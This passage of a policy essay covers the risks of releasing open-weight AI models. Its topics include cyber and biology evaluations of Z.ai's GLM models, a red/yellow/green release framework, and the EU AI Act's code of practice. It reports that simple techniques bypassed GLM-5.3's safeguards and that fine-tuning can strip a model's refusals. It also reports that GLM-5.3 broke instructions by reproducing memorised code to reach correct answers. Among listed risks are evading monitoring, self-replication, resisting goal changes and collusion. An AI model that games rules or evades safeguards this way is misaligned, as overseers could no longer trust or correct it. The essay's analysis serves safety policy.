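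An evaluator would first specify the harm, the actor and what that actor already has. The evaluator would then identify the bottleneck that the model eases and measure how much faster, easier or more reliable it makes the attack. The evaluator would also record what people still have to do themselves, which physical obstacles remain, and whether the same capability helps defenders.

Two biology results that CSIS cites show why the remaining obstacles matter. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean a success rate of about 34% in the group with the model. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed a series of practical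 tasks.

Together, the two results suggest that the models tested helped more with planning than with laboratory work. An evaluator who saw only the first might conclude that the model brought novices close to a weapon, and one who saw only the second might dismiss the risk. The trial used models from mid-2025, and a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that there was no effect.

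Testing a whole path is slow and expensive, and in biology evaluators can't safely test the final steps, so they will have to estimate part of it. But this approach can identify barriers outside the model, which is particularly valuable for open weights. If the main remaining obstacle is obtaining synthetic genetic material, screening orders for it will help no matter which model an attacker uses, even after the weights are public.

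CSIS also recommends repeating evaluations after material changes in a model's performance. The people responsible for the remaining barriers can learn from a later test that they need to strengthen them, even though an open model can't be recalled.

### When withholding the weights makes a difference

A failed test is a reason to withhold a model only if withholding it reduces the harm. Given the reasoning about marginal risk, withholding matters most when a model is well ahead of other open models in a dangerous domain and few other developers could soon match it.

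Even then, it may only delay the danger. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its index measures general ability, so the lag may be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous capability. Four months might be long enough for software companies to fix many of the flaws a new model can find, but it is probably too short to build new defences against a biological attack.

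Critics of restrictions add that a ban can't work because weights spread around the world within minutes and only law-abiding users would obey it. MacCarthy replies that a government can still reach the platforms that distribute models and the cloud companies that run them, which would make a banned model much less convenient to use. He concedes that US law can't easily reach foreign developers and facilities, and he looks to cooperation with China for a solution. The critics' objection is strongest against banning a model whose weights are already public, and much weaker against testing one while the developer still holds the only copy.

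## Z.ai's GLM models: outside tests, staged release and a published framework

Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, became more cautious about releasing model weights during 2026. It published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June without a safety framework, so most of the public evidence about the model's dangers came from outsiders who tested it after release. In August it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of checks. In November it published a framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

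### Outside tests of GLM-5.2

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

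Those refusals reflect well on Opus 4.7's safeguards, but they leave its full capability unmeasured. The claim that GLM-5.2 is a few months behind Opus 4.7 in cyber security therefore needs support from other tests.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, largely avoided this problem. It used versions of the leading closed models without their outer safeguards, and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores, in per cent:

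| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (private programming test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber security at release, at about the level of Opus 4.6 but well behind the best closed models. An earlier Axios report, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), cited two security firms that found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. Both results could be right, because finding a flaw is a different task from building an attack with it.

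ExploitBench gives credit for 16 signs of progress, from triggering a crash to running the attacker's own code, so a model can score 21% without completing a fifth of its attacks. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 32.2% in Z.ai's tests. But when the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, it didn't achieve the most severe outcome on any of the 41 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

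CAISI's results on refusals also complicate SaferAI's. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without stating one. It seems to have learned to react to stated malicious intent, which a sensible attacker would leave out. In biology, it answered more sensitive questions than the American models but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured how detailed those answers were but not whether they were correct, so the results don't show how useful they would be.

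Neither account describes a worst-case test. CAISI left in place the refusals Z.ai had trained into GLM-5.2 and didn't retrain the model for harmful uses. Z.ai later made GLM-5.3 purely by training GLM-5.2 further, and in the company's tests the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, which suggests how much difference retraining could make. Anyone with similar resources could have started from the same public weights. Although the July scores were accurate for the model people had downloaded, they were a poor measure of what a well-funded group might make from it.

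### How the UK institute measured the gap

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that leading open models trail closed models by four to seven months in cyber security. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

For each open model, AISI looked for the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their release dates. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on attacks on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

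| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Company network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Company network | None; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | Probably over 7 months |

The lowest and highest figures in the estimate therefore come from different tests of the same model. The last row doesn't fit the estimate, because Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than DeepSeek's model and wasn't among the best closed models even then. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going.

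The short tasks are better evidence, although only eight of them are at expert level. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get the best performance out of them. But its simulated networks have no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. The estimate also covers only cybersecurity, and AISI warns against applying it to other dangers.

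Measuring the gap in months can also hide a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances in April. AISI warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would improve as much.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks by itself, and that simple techniques often bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their account is consistent with the US government's estimate of a four-month lag, reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview, so the lag seems to have stayed roughly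 constant through this jump in capability, giving defenders about four months to prepare for each advance.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, someone could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model. Marginal risk depends partly on these price differences, which OpenAI left out of its comparison for gpt-oss.

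### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, and said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so capable. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments, while Z.ai tested the model and strengthened its controls. Tse and colleagues, who wrote the framework, list the later steps as wider access through Z.ai's own service, then release of the full weights once the safety evaluations and release preparations were complete.

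Z.ai disclosed more about GLM-5.3 than about GLM-5.2, for which it had reported no cyber results. It said GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly ahead of the best closed models it compared. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, well behind GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.5%. But neither Axios nor Tse and colleagues report what the partners found, or what result would have stopped the release. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the checks could have changed the decision to release the model or only the release date.

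The stages were also less separate than the plan suggests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions from $18 a month at a time when the large model's weights were still unpublished. That is a reasonable intermediate stage, because Z.ai could monitor subscribers and cut them off. But Z.ai had already published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, which is harder to explain. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic later used even this version to build an attack from published information about software flaws. Staged release does little good if the developer releases a smaller model with similar abilities without the same stages.

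Two weeks is also very little time for defenders. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, some in software as widely used as Linux. It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. That would help, but maintainers can't write and test that many fixes in two weeks, let alone get everyone to install them. The delay left time to discover a reason to stop the release, but not to make the world much safer before the weights came out.

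Tests after the release suggest that the strengthened controls had little effect on offensive work. Irregular, which tests AI security, found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks and completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although the scenarios weren't identical.

### Lines, dimensions and zones

Tse and colleagues take their limits from a broader framework that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2026. The framework sets red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that a developer needs stronger safety measures. The lines cover cyber attack, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

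To judge how close an open-weight model is to a line, a developer considers four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where and how people will run the model, and who can oversee it.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm with it. The possible attackers range from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with as much money and expertise as an AI developer.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do that makes the harm possible. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the model by retraining it.
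- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds that amount. The same weights could therefore be too dangerous one year and acceptable later, as Thinking Machines also argues.

Thresholds are lower for open weights because the developer gives up controls that reduce a closed model's risk, and because the release reaches every kind of attacker at once. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability, measured at release, than a closed one, but they don't say how much lower.

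The assessment puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights if the remaining risk is acceptable for both the original model and modified versions. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or widen it in stages, for example by giving the model to vetted researchers or offering it only through a monitored service. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. If a model is found to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, only defences outside the model remain.

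### Working a model through the framework

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of Heron, a hypothetical model that is good at breaking into networks. The company decides that a model enters the yellow zone if it breaks into five of ten simulated networks, and the red zone if it breaks into eight.

| Dimension | What the company finds |
|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Anyone could run Heron on rented computers, with no monitoring |
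| Threat source | Beginners couldn't retrain it, but a criminal group could, and could share the result |
| Enabling capability | It breaks into three networks as trained, and six after malicious retraining |
| Societal resilience | Most banks have fixed the flaws it exploits, but most hospitals have not |

If the company kept Heron on its own servers, the relevant figure would be three, and Heron would be in the green zone. For an open release it is six, which puts Heron in the yellow zone. The company might first let hospital security teams use the model to find their own hospitals' weaknesses, then sell monitored access, and publish the weights after most hospitals had fixed the problems. This would make society better able to cope with Heron without changing the model. If retraining had raised the figure to nine, the company would have to suspend the release.

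In the example, the company chose exact limits, and one dimension mostly decided the result. The framework calls for "a holistic judgment" of all four dimensions and gives no numerical rule for combining them, so assessors who agree on the facts about a model can still disagree about releasing it. Suppose they rate Heron from 1 to 5 on each dimension, with 4 for environment, 3 for threat source, 4 for capability and 3 for resilience. If they average the first three, the danger is about 3.7, which exceeds the resilience of 3, so Heron crosses the threshold. But one assessor might argue that an attack needs all three conditions, so the lowest rating limits the danger. The danger is then 3, which doesn't exceed the resilience, so Heron doesn't cross the threshold.

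A fixed formula wouldn't necessarily be better, because nobody knows the right weights and a precise score could hide that ignorance. OpenAI's process also ends in an overall judgement. But the developer is judging its own product, and under a loose rule it can nearly always find a way to approve the release. A developer could reduce this problem by writing down its ratings, and how it will combine them, before it sees the test results. It could then ask outside assessors to rate the same model.

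Developers should also avoid counting the same danger twice. Heron's score of six already includes what an attacker could gain by retraining it, so the company should not also lower the yellow line from five to four because attackers can retrain open models. Tse and colleagues apply the lower threshold to capability as released, but they also want developers to measure capability after retraining. Developers should specify which score they compare with which threshold.

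Another weakness of the yellow zone is that the framework doesn't specify what has to happen before a staged release can move to its final stage, publishing the weights, which is the only stage the developer can't undo. Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable release channel, but they don't assign the model to a zone. If it was in the yellow zone in mid-August, publishing the weights about two weeks later treated it as green, and something should have justified the change, such as a reassuring test result or a large improvement in defences.

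### Loss of control

The framework adopts red lines for loss of control but omits it from the list of risks, which covers only dangers that open release makes worse. Tse and colleagues promise to add loss of control if evidence emerges that open release worsens it.

This is consistent, because an outcome can be unacceptable whether or not openness makes it more likely. Events in 2026 also give this position some support. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's closed models, and The Straits Times reports no evidence that agents built on Chinese models had escaped their operators' control by themselves.

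Even so, leaving loss of control off the list seems unwise. Openness may not make a model more likely to escape control, but it makes the problem harder to end because the developer can't withdraw the copies. Tse and colleagues make a similar point in another context, warning that flaws in a popular open model, including an ability to evade monitoring, can spread to many applications whose owners don't have to install a fix. They also want developers to disclose how they monitor a model's internal reasoning for any harmful intentions that its answers don't reveal.

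Because of this omission, a developer that plans its tests from the risk list might never test for one of the red lines it has adopted. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report linked to the broader framework, includes suitable tests, which assess strategic deception and self-replication. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after instructions not to do so, and so reached correct answers by breaking the rules. A test that recorded only the correct answers would have missed this behaviour.

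### Has anyone applied the framework to GLM?

Tse and colleagues report no test results for any GLM model, and none of the outside assessments described above assigns any of them to a green, yellow or red zone. CAISI and AISI compare GLM models with other models, which helps estimate marginal risk but doesn't establish whether total risk is acceptable.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades developers on several severe risks, using categories from European rules. It gives Z.ai a C+ with 59.3 points, above Google's 50.9 and below Anthropic's 73.5. But its tests for weapons and cyber attacks include collections of harmful requests. A model can therefore score well partly by refusing, and refusals offer little protection once the weights are public.

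Z.ai could fill the gap by publishing the zone it chose, its reasoning on each dimension and the kind of attacker it assumed. It helped write the framework and had already arranged partner tests of GLM-5.3. It could leave out the partners' tasks and any working attack, so the disclosure would reveal very little to attackers while showing other developers how to apply the framework to a real model.

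### The case for publishing the weights

Tse and colleagues discuss the benefits of openness before its risks, and they quote the view in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the benefits may outweigh the added danger. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, and poorly funded researchers can build on work they couldn't have paid for. Companies and governments can use advanced AI without depending on a few powerful firms and countries. The industry letter that Nvidia published in July makes much the same case for outside scrutiny.

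GLM-5.2, an open model, helped Hugging Face respond to the July break-in when a commercial model wouldn't, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The same compliance that worried SaferAI made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face during the attack. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can later stop millions.

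Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. The Hugging Face case supports his caution in one respect, since the defender was a technology company with the staff and computers to run a very large model at short notice, which few hospitals could do.

Much of the case for openness is compatible with a slower release. Vetted defenders can use a model before its weights are public, as Z.ai's partners did, and outside researchers can examine it under controlled access. Tse and colleagues accept that such arrangements preserve many of the benefits of openness. They preserve independence least, because whoever controls access can refuse it, charge for it or withdraw it. A country or company that wants AI nobody else can switch off needs the weights. A developer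 that values this independence has to weigh it against the danger that attackers will also have copies that nobody can switch off.

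## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union has tied a published list of dangerous capabilities to the AI Act, a law with penalties. By contrast, Z.ai helped write the framework for its own models, and nobody can fine it for ignoring the framework's zones. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. The list is in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025.

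Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. One that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must satisfy the Commission in another way. The Act places these duties on a model's "provider", usually the developer that puts it on the European market.

### Which models the rules cover

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, by which a model probably counts if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A chess program trained with ten times that much computing doesn't count, because it can only play chess.

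Much heavier duties apply to the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Commission can add others. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have models in this category. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

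Training computation is easy to estimate but can be a poor guide to danger. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training data. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. With the same amount of data, the 70-billion-parameter version comes to about 0.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is below the threshold. Yet the two models did almost equally well on WMDP's biology questions. The Commission calls computing "an imperfect proxy" and could designate the smaller model, but someone would first have to notice that it deserved attention.

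### Four risks and an appendix

A provider that follows the safety chapter must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Loss of control is compulsory whether or not open release makes it worse, unlike in the framework that Z.ai helped write.

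An appendix lists possible sources of risk. Fourteen are capabilities, including most of the nine that Shevlane and colleagues named in 2023 and more ordinary ones such as using tools and processing images. Ten are tendencies, such as resisting changes to the model's goals or "colluding" with other models. The remaining 13 are conditions of use, including how the developer distributes the model, how easily users can remove its safeguards, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to treat the method of release as a source of risk in its own right.

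Like other capability lists, the appendix gives attackers very little help. It also doesn't set the level at which any capability becomes unacceptable, so each provider has to work that out.

### From the list to a release decision

A provider must finalise a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model is in the systemic-risk category, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy.

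The provider next identifies the risks. It includes the four compulsory ones, uses the appendix to look for others, and writes scenarios for how each might lead to harm.

The provider must then test the model, including through open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. This partly addresses the worry that developers who rely on a catalogue will overlook dangers it omits. Testers must also match the methods available to the attackers in the scenarios, including further training of the model where appropriate, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. For an open-weight model, this amounts to a worst-case test, which RAND's review of 37 model families suggests few developers would otherwise run. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless the provider has searched properly and found none, or the model is no riskier than one already accepted.

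The provider then compares the results with capability thresholds, called "systemic risk tiers" in the code. Each of the four risks must have measurable tiers, with at least one above the model's current level. The provider adds a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model or attackers get past the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must hold the model back, restrict it, or withdraw it. It must then improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

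The code's weak point is that each company chooses both its tiers and its standard of acceptability, so two companies could in good faith reach opposite decisions about the same model. But each company has to justify its tiers to the AI Office. That is an improvement on what happened with gpt-oss, when METR asked to see OpenAI's thresholds and never did.

The code offers providers a shortcut for models that are no riskier than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have gone through the full process or have been on the market before the code was published, and the provider must know enough about it to make the comparison. A model admitted through the shortcut hasn't completed the full process, so it apparently can't serve as the reference for the next one. That should prevent a series of small increases in risk from escaping assessment. The exception for older models is harder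 to defend because some of them were never thoroughly assessed, though a provider can't use an older model as a reference if it has reason to think the model is unsafe.

The provider sends the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release, but the office doesn't have to approve it first. The provider must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. It must also report serious incidents, with deadlines ranging from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health or property.

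### What the public can see

The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets much less.

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, including the tiers | In full | A summary |
| Results of the risk assessment | All relevant test results, with descriptions of the tests | A high-level description |
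| Examples from each relevant test | At least five chosen at random, and more on request | None required |
| Safeguards and security measures | In full, including the safeguards' limitations | A high-level description |
| Reasons for going ahead | A detailed justification | No separate requirement |

Even the summaries are compulsory only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A provider may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards or security. It doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report if the model qualified through the shortcut.

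Neither ground for removal covers information just because it would help an attacker, such as which biological task a model does best. This hardly matters in practice, because a high-level summary can omit such details. The commercial ground is more worrying, because a company could call an embarrassing score commercially sensitive and an outsider couldn't tell whether it was. The AI Office could tell, since it holds the full report, but the Act binds it to confidentiality.

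The Future of Life Institute copy of the chapter also requires providers to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, again with an exception for models that qualify through the shortcut. A provider can't retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow its disclosure rules, and it normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. The public could therefore learn from an evaluator what a company had left out.

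This division suits dangerous-capability results reasonably well. Officials need the detailed scores to challenge a decision, whereas most readers need to know what the company tested, how hard it tried and what it concluded. The exact tiers should also be public, for the same reasons as OpenAI's thresholds.

### Which exemptions open models keep

Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission has published online, sets four basic duties for providers of general-purpose models. Providers of open-source models are exempt from two of them unless their models pose systemic risk.

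| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Applies |
| Give information to companies building on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | Not required | Applies |
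| Protect the weights from theft | Not required | Applies until the weights are public |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) adds that a developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, or if it collects personal data for any purpose except security from people who want access. Developers of many open-weight models with restrictive licences will therefore have to meet the ordinary documentation requirements.

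Downloading an open model reveals its weights but not how the developer tested them, so the idea behind the exemption, that an open model is already transparent, is only partly right. An open developer below the systemic-risk threshold doesn't have to test for any of the four risks, or tell regulators the results if it does.

### Fine-tuning a downloaded model

Verity, a hypothetical company in Lyon that reviews contracts, downloads an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters. The original developer used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it, so the model is in the systemic-risk category. Verity then trains it on two billion tokens of contracts.

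According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes the change is significant when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. For Verity, that threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The table uses the same rule of thumb as before and adds two other things Verity might do.

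| What Verity does | Training data | Operations | Provider under the one-third test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts the model to contracts | 2 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | No |
| Removes the model's refusals | 10 million tokens | 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | No |
| Retrains the model on a huge scale | 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |

If Verity couldn't find out or estimate the original figure, it would use a third of 10<sup>25</sup> instead, and the answers would be the same.

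In the first case, Verity uses less than a thousandth of the computing power that would make it a provider. It may still have duties as a business that sells or uses an AI system, but it doesn't have to assess the model for biological or cyber risks. In the third case, it must assess the model for those risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the new provider only has to document its own changes but takes on every systemic-risk duty, including notifying the Commission.

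The second case shows that a test based on computing can miss dangerous changes. Removing the model's refusals changes the danger far more than teaching it about contracts, but needs much less computing. The same would be true if a start-up added a small, carefully chosen set of biology data. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), so the rule leaves nearly all modified versions without a new responsible provider.

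The Commission has some room to act because it judges significant changes case by case. It could argue that a company that deliberately removed a model's safeguards had significantly changed the model's systemic risk. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Most of the responsibility therefore stays with the original developer. This is sensible when someone removes a model's refusals, since a developer that follows the code should have tested a version without them before publishing the weights. It works less well for the biology start-up, because the developer may never have seen the start-up's data. A better rule would also make modifiers responsible if they knowingly removed safeguards or added hazardous knowledge and then shared the result, however little computing power they used.

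### Who has signed

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai weren't listed as signatories, so the code's appendix doesn't directly bind the developers of many of the most widely used open-weight models.

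Declining to sign the code doesn't exempt a provider from the Act, which covers any provider, wherever it is based, that puts a model on the European market, including by offering it for download. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there before they put a model on the market. Article 54 of the Act exempts providers of open-source models from this requirement unless the models pose systemic risk.

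### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding information, obtaining access to a model, ordering corrective measures, and imposing fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission has started enforcement cautiously. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* describes the first step as a request for information, with no published finding against any company. The requests concern security, and because that duty ends for an open model once its weights are public, they say little about how the Commission will treat open releases. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office prefers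 technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when voluntary compliance fails.

That approach depends on companies being frank. In March, an official told Bertuzzi (2026) that larger providers had been reluctant to share information, including the compulsory summary of their training data (*EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The AI Office also needs specialists who can recognise a weak test. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

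The practical pressure on a foreign developer to comply depends on how much business it does in Europe. A developer that sells subscriptions there has customers and revenue to lose, while one that only uploads weights from abroad may have neither, and the Commission could struggle to collect a fine from it.

### American and Chinese rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety. The law makes no exception for open weights. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for the largest companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027,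 is broadly similar and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Both laws rely more on public disclosure and less on detailed confidential reports than the European code does.

MacCarthy attributes the apparent exclusion of open-weight models from the US government's voluntary review partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models. He considers the review voluntary in name only, since a company that refuses might face export controls. He would make compliance a condition of access to the American market for every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic. The EU already has a similar requirement for models with systemic risk.

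China's AI Safety Governance Framework reached version 3.0 in September 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that version 2.0, which the country's most influential AI standards body released a year earlier, responded to the worldwide spread of open-source models and covered more risks than the first version. The framework began as guidance and has no fines of its own, so a Chinese developer that publishes a powerful model can face stricter formal duties in the EU than the framework imposes at home, although other Chinese rules also apply.

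### Can the duties reach released weights?

Critics object that several of the European duties require control that an open-weight developer no longer has. Under the code, providers are supposed to withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable, but a developer can't recall published weights.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. No government could have had the same effect on a model whose weights were already public. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

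The objection is correct about recall, but the code's most important duties apply while the developer still has the only copy of the model. The developer must test the model, compare the results with its tiers and decide whether to go ahead. The code also gives staged access as an example of a safeguard, and mentions not publishing the weights at first. After release, a developer can still watch public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse. This is much weaker than monitoring its own servers, but it might reveal a wrong assumption in the original assessment in time to affect the next model.

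The timing of the Model Report is a more serious defect. Providers can deliver it on the day of release, and the AI Office can allow those acting in good faith to send a shorter interim report first and the full version up to 15 business days later. A late report does limited harm for a closed model because the AI Office can still order restrictions, but the full report on an open model could arrive three weeks after the weights had spread. The AI Office should refuse the extension for open releases and ask for the full report at least two weeks before release, when the provider's safety framework has to be ready anyway.

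## Publishing software vulnerabilities: what it did to attacks

Under the European code, the public sees little more than a summary of what a developer learns about its model's dangerous capabilities. In software security, by contrast, researchers who find a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit) usually publish it after warning the company that can fix it. Critics have long objected that publication helps attackers. Attacks on computers leave records, so researchers can test this objection by counting attacks before and after publication.

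### What software security publishes

"Publishing vulnerabilities" is as ambiguous as "publishing the catalogue", because people in the field publish several kinds of information.

| Published item | What a reader gets | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A list of attack techniques, such as MITRE ATT&CK | Kinds of behaviour, such as sending staff fake emails | A capability list |
| A register of flaws | The name of a product and what is wrong with it | A model ranking |
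| Working attack code | Something to run | A downloadable model whose safeguards somebody has removed |

These studies measure what happened after people published particular flaws, sometimes with attack code. They are therefore better evidence about publishing rankings and detailed findings than about publishing lists of categories, which don't give an attacker a target. The studies cover nothing closely comparable to a public test set such as WMDP.

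### Counting attacks on decoy computers

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used records from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public register of about 6,000 and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. At any given time, a flaw was secret, published without a patch (a software fix), or patched.

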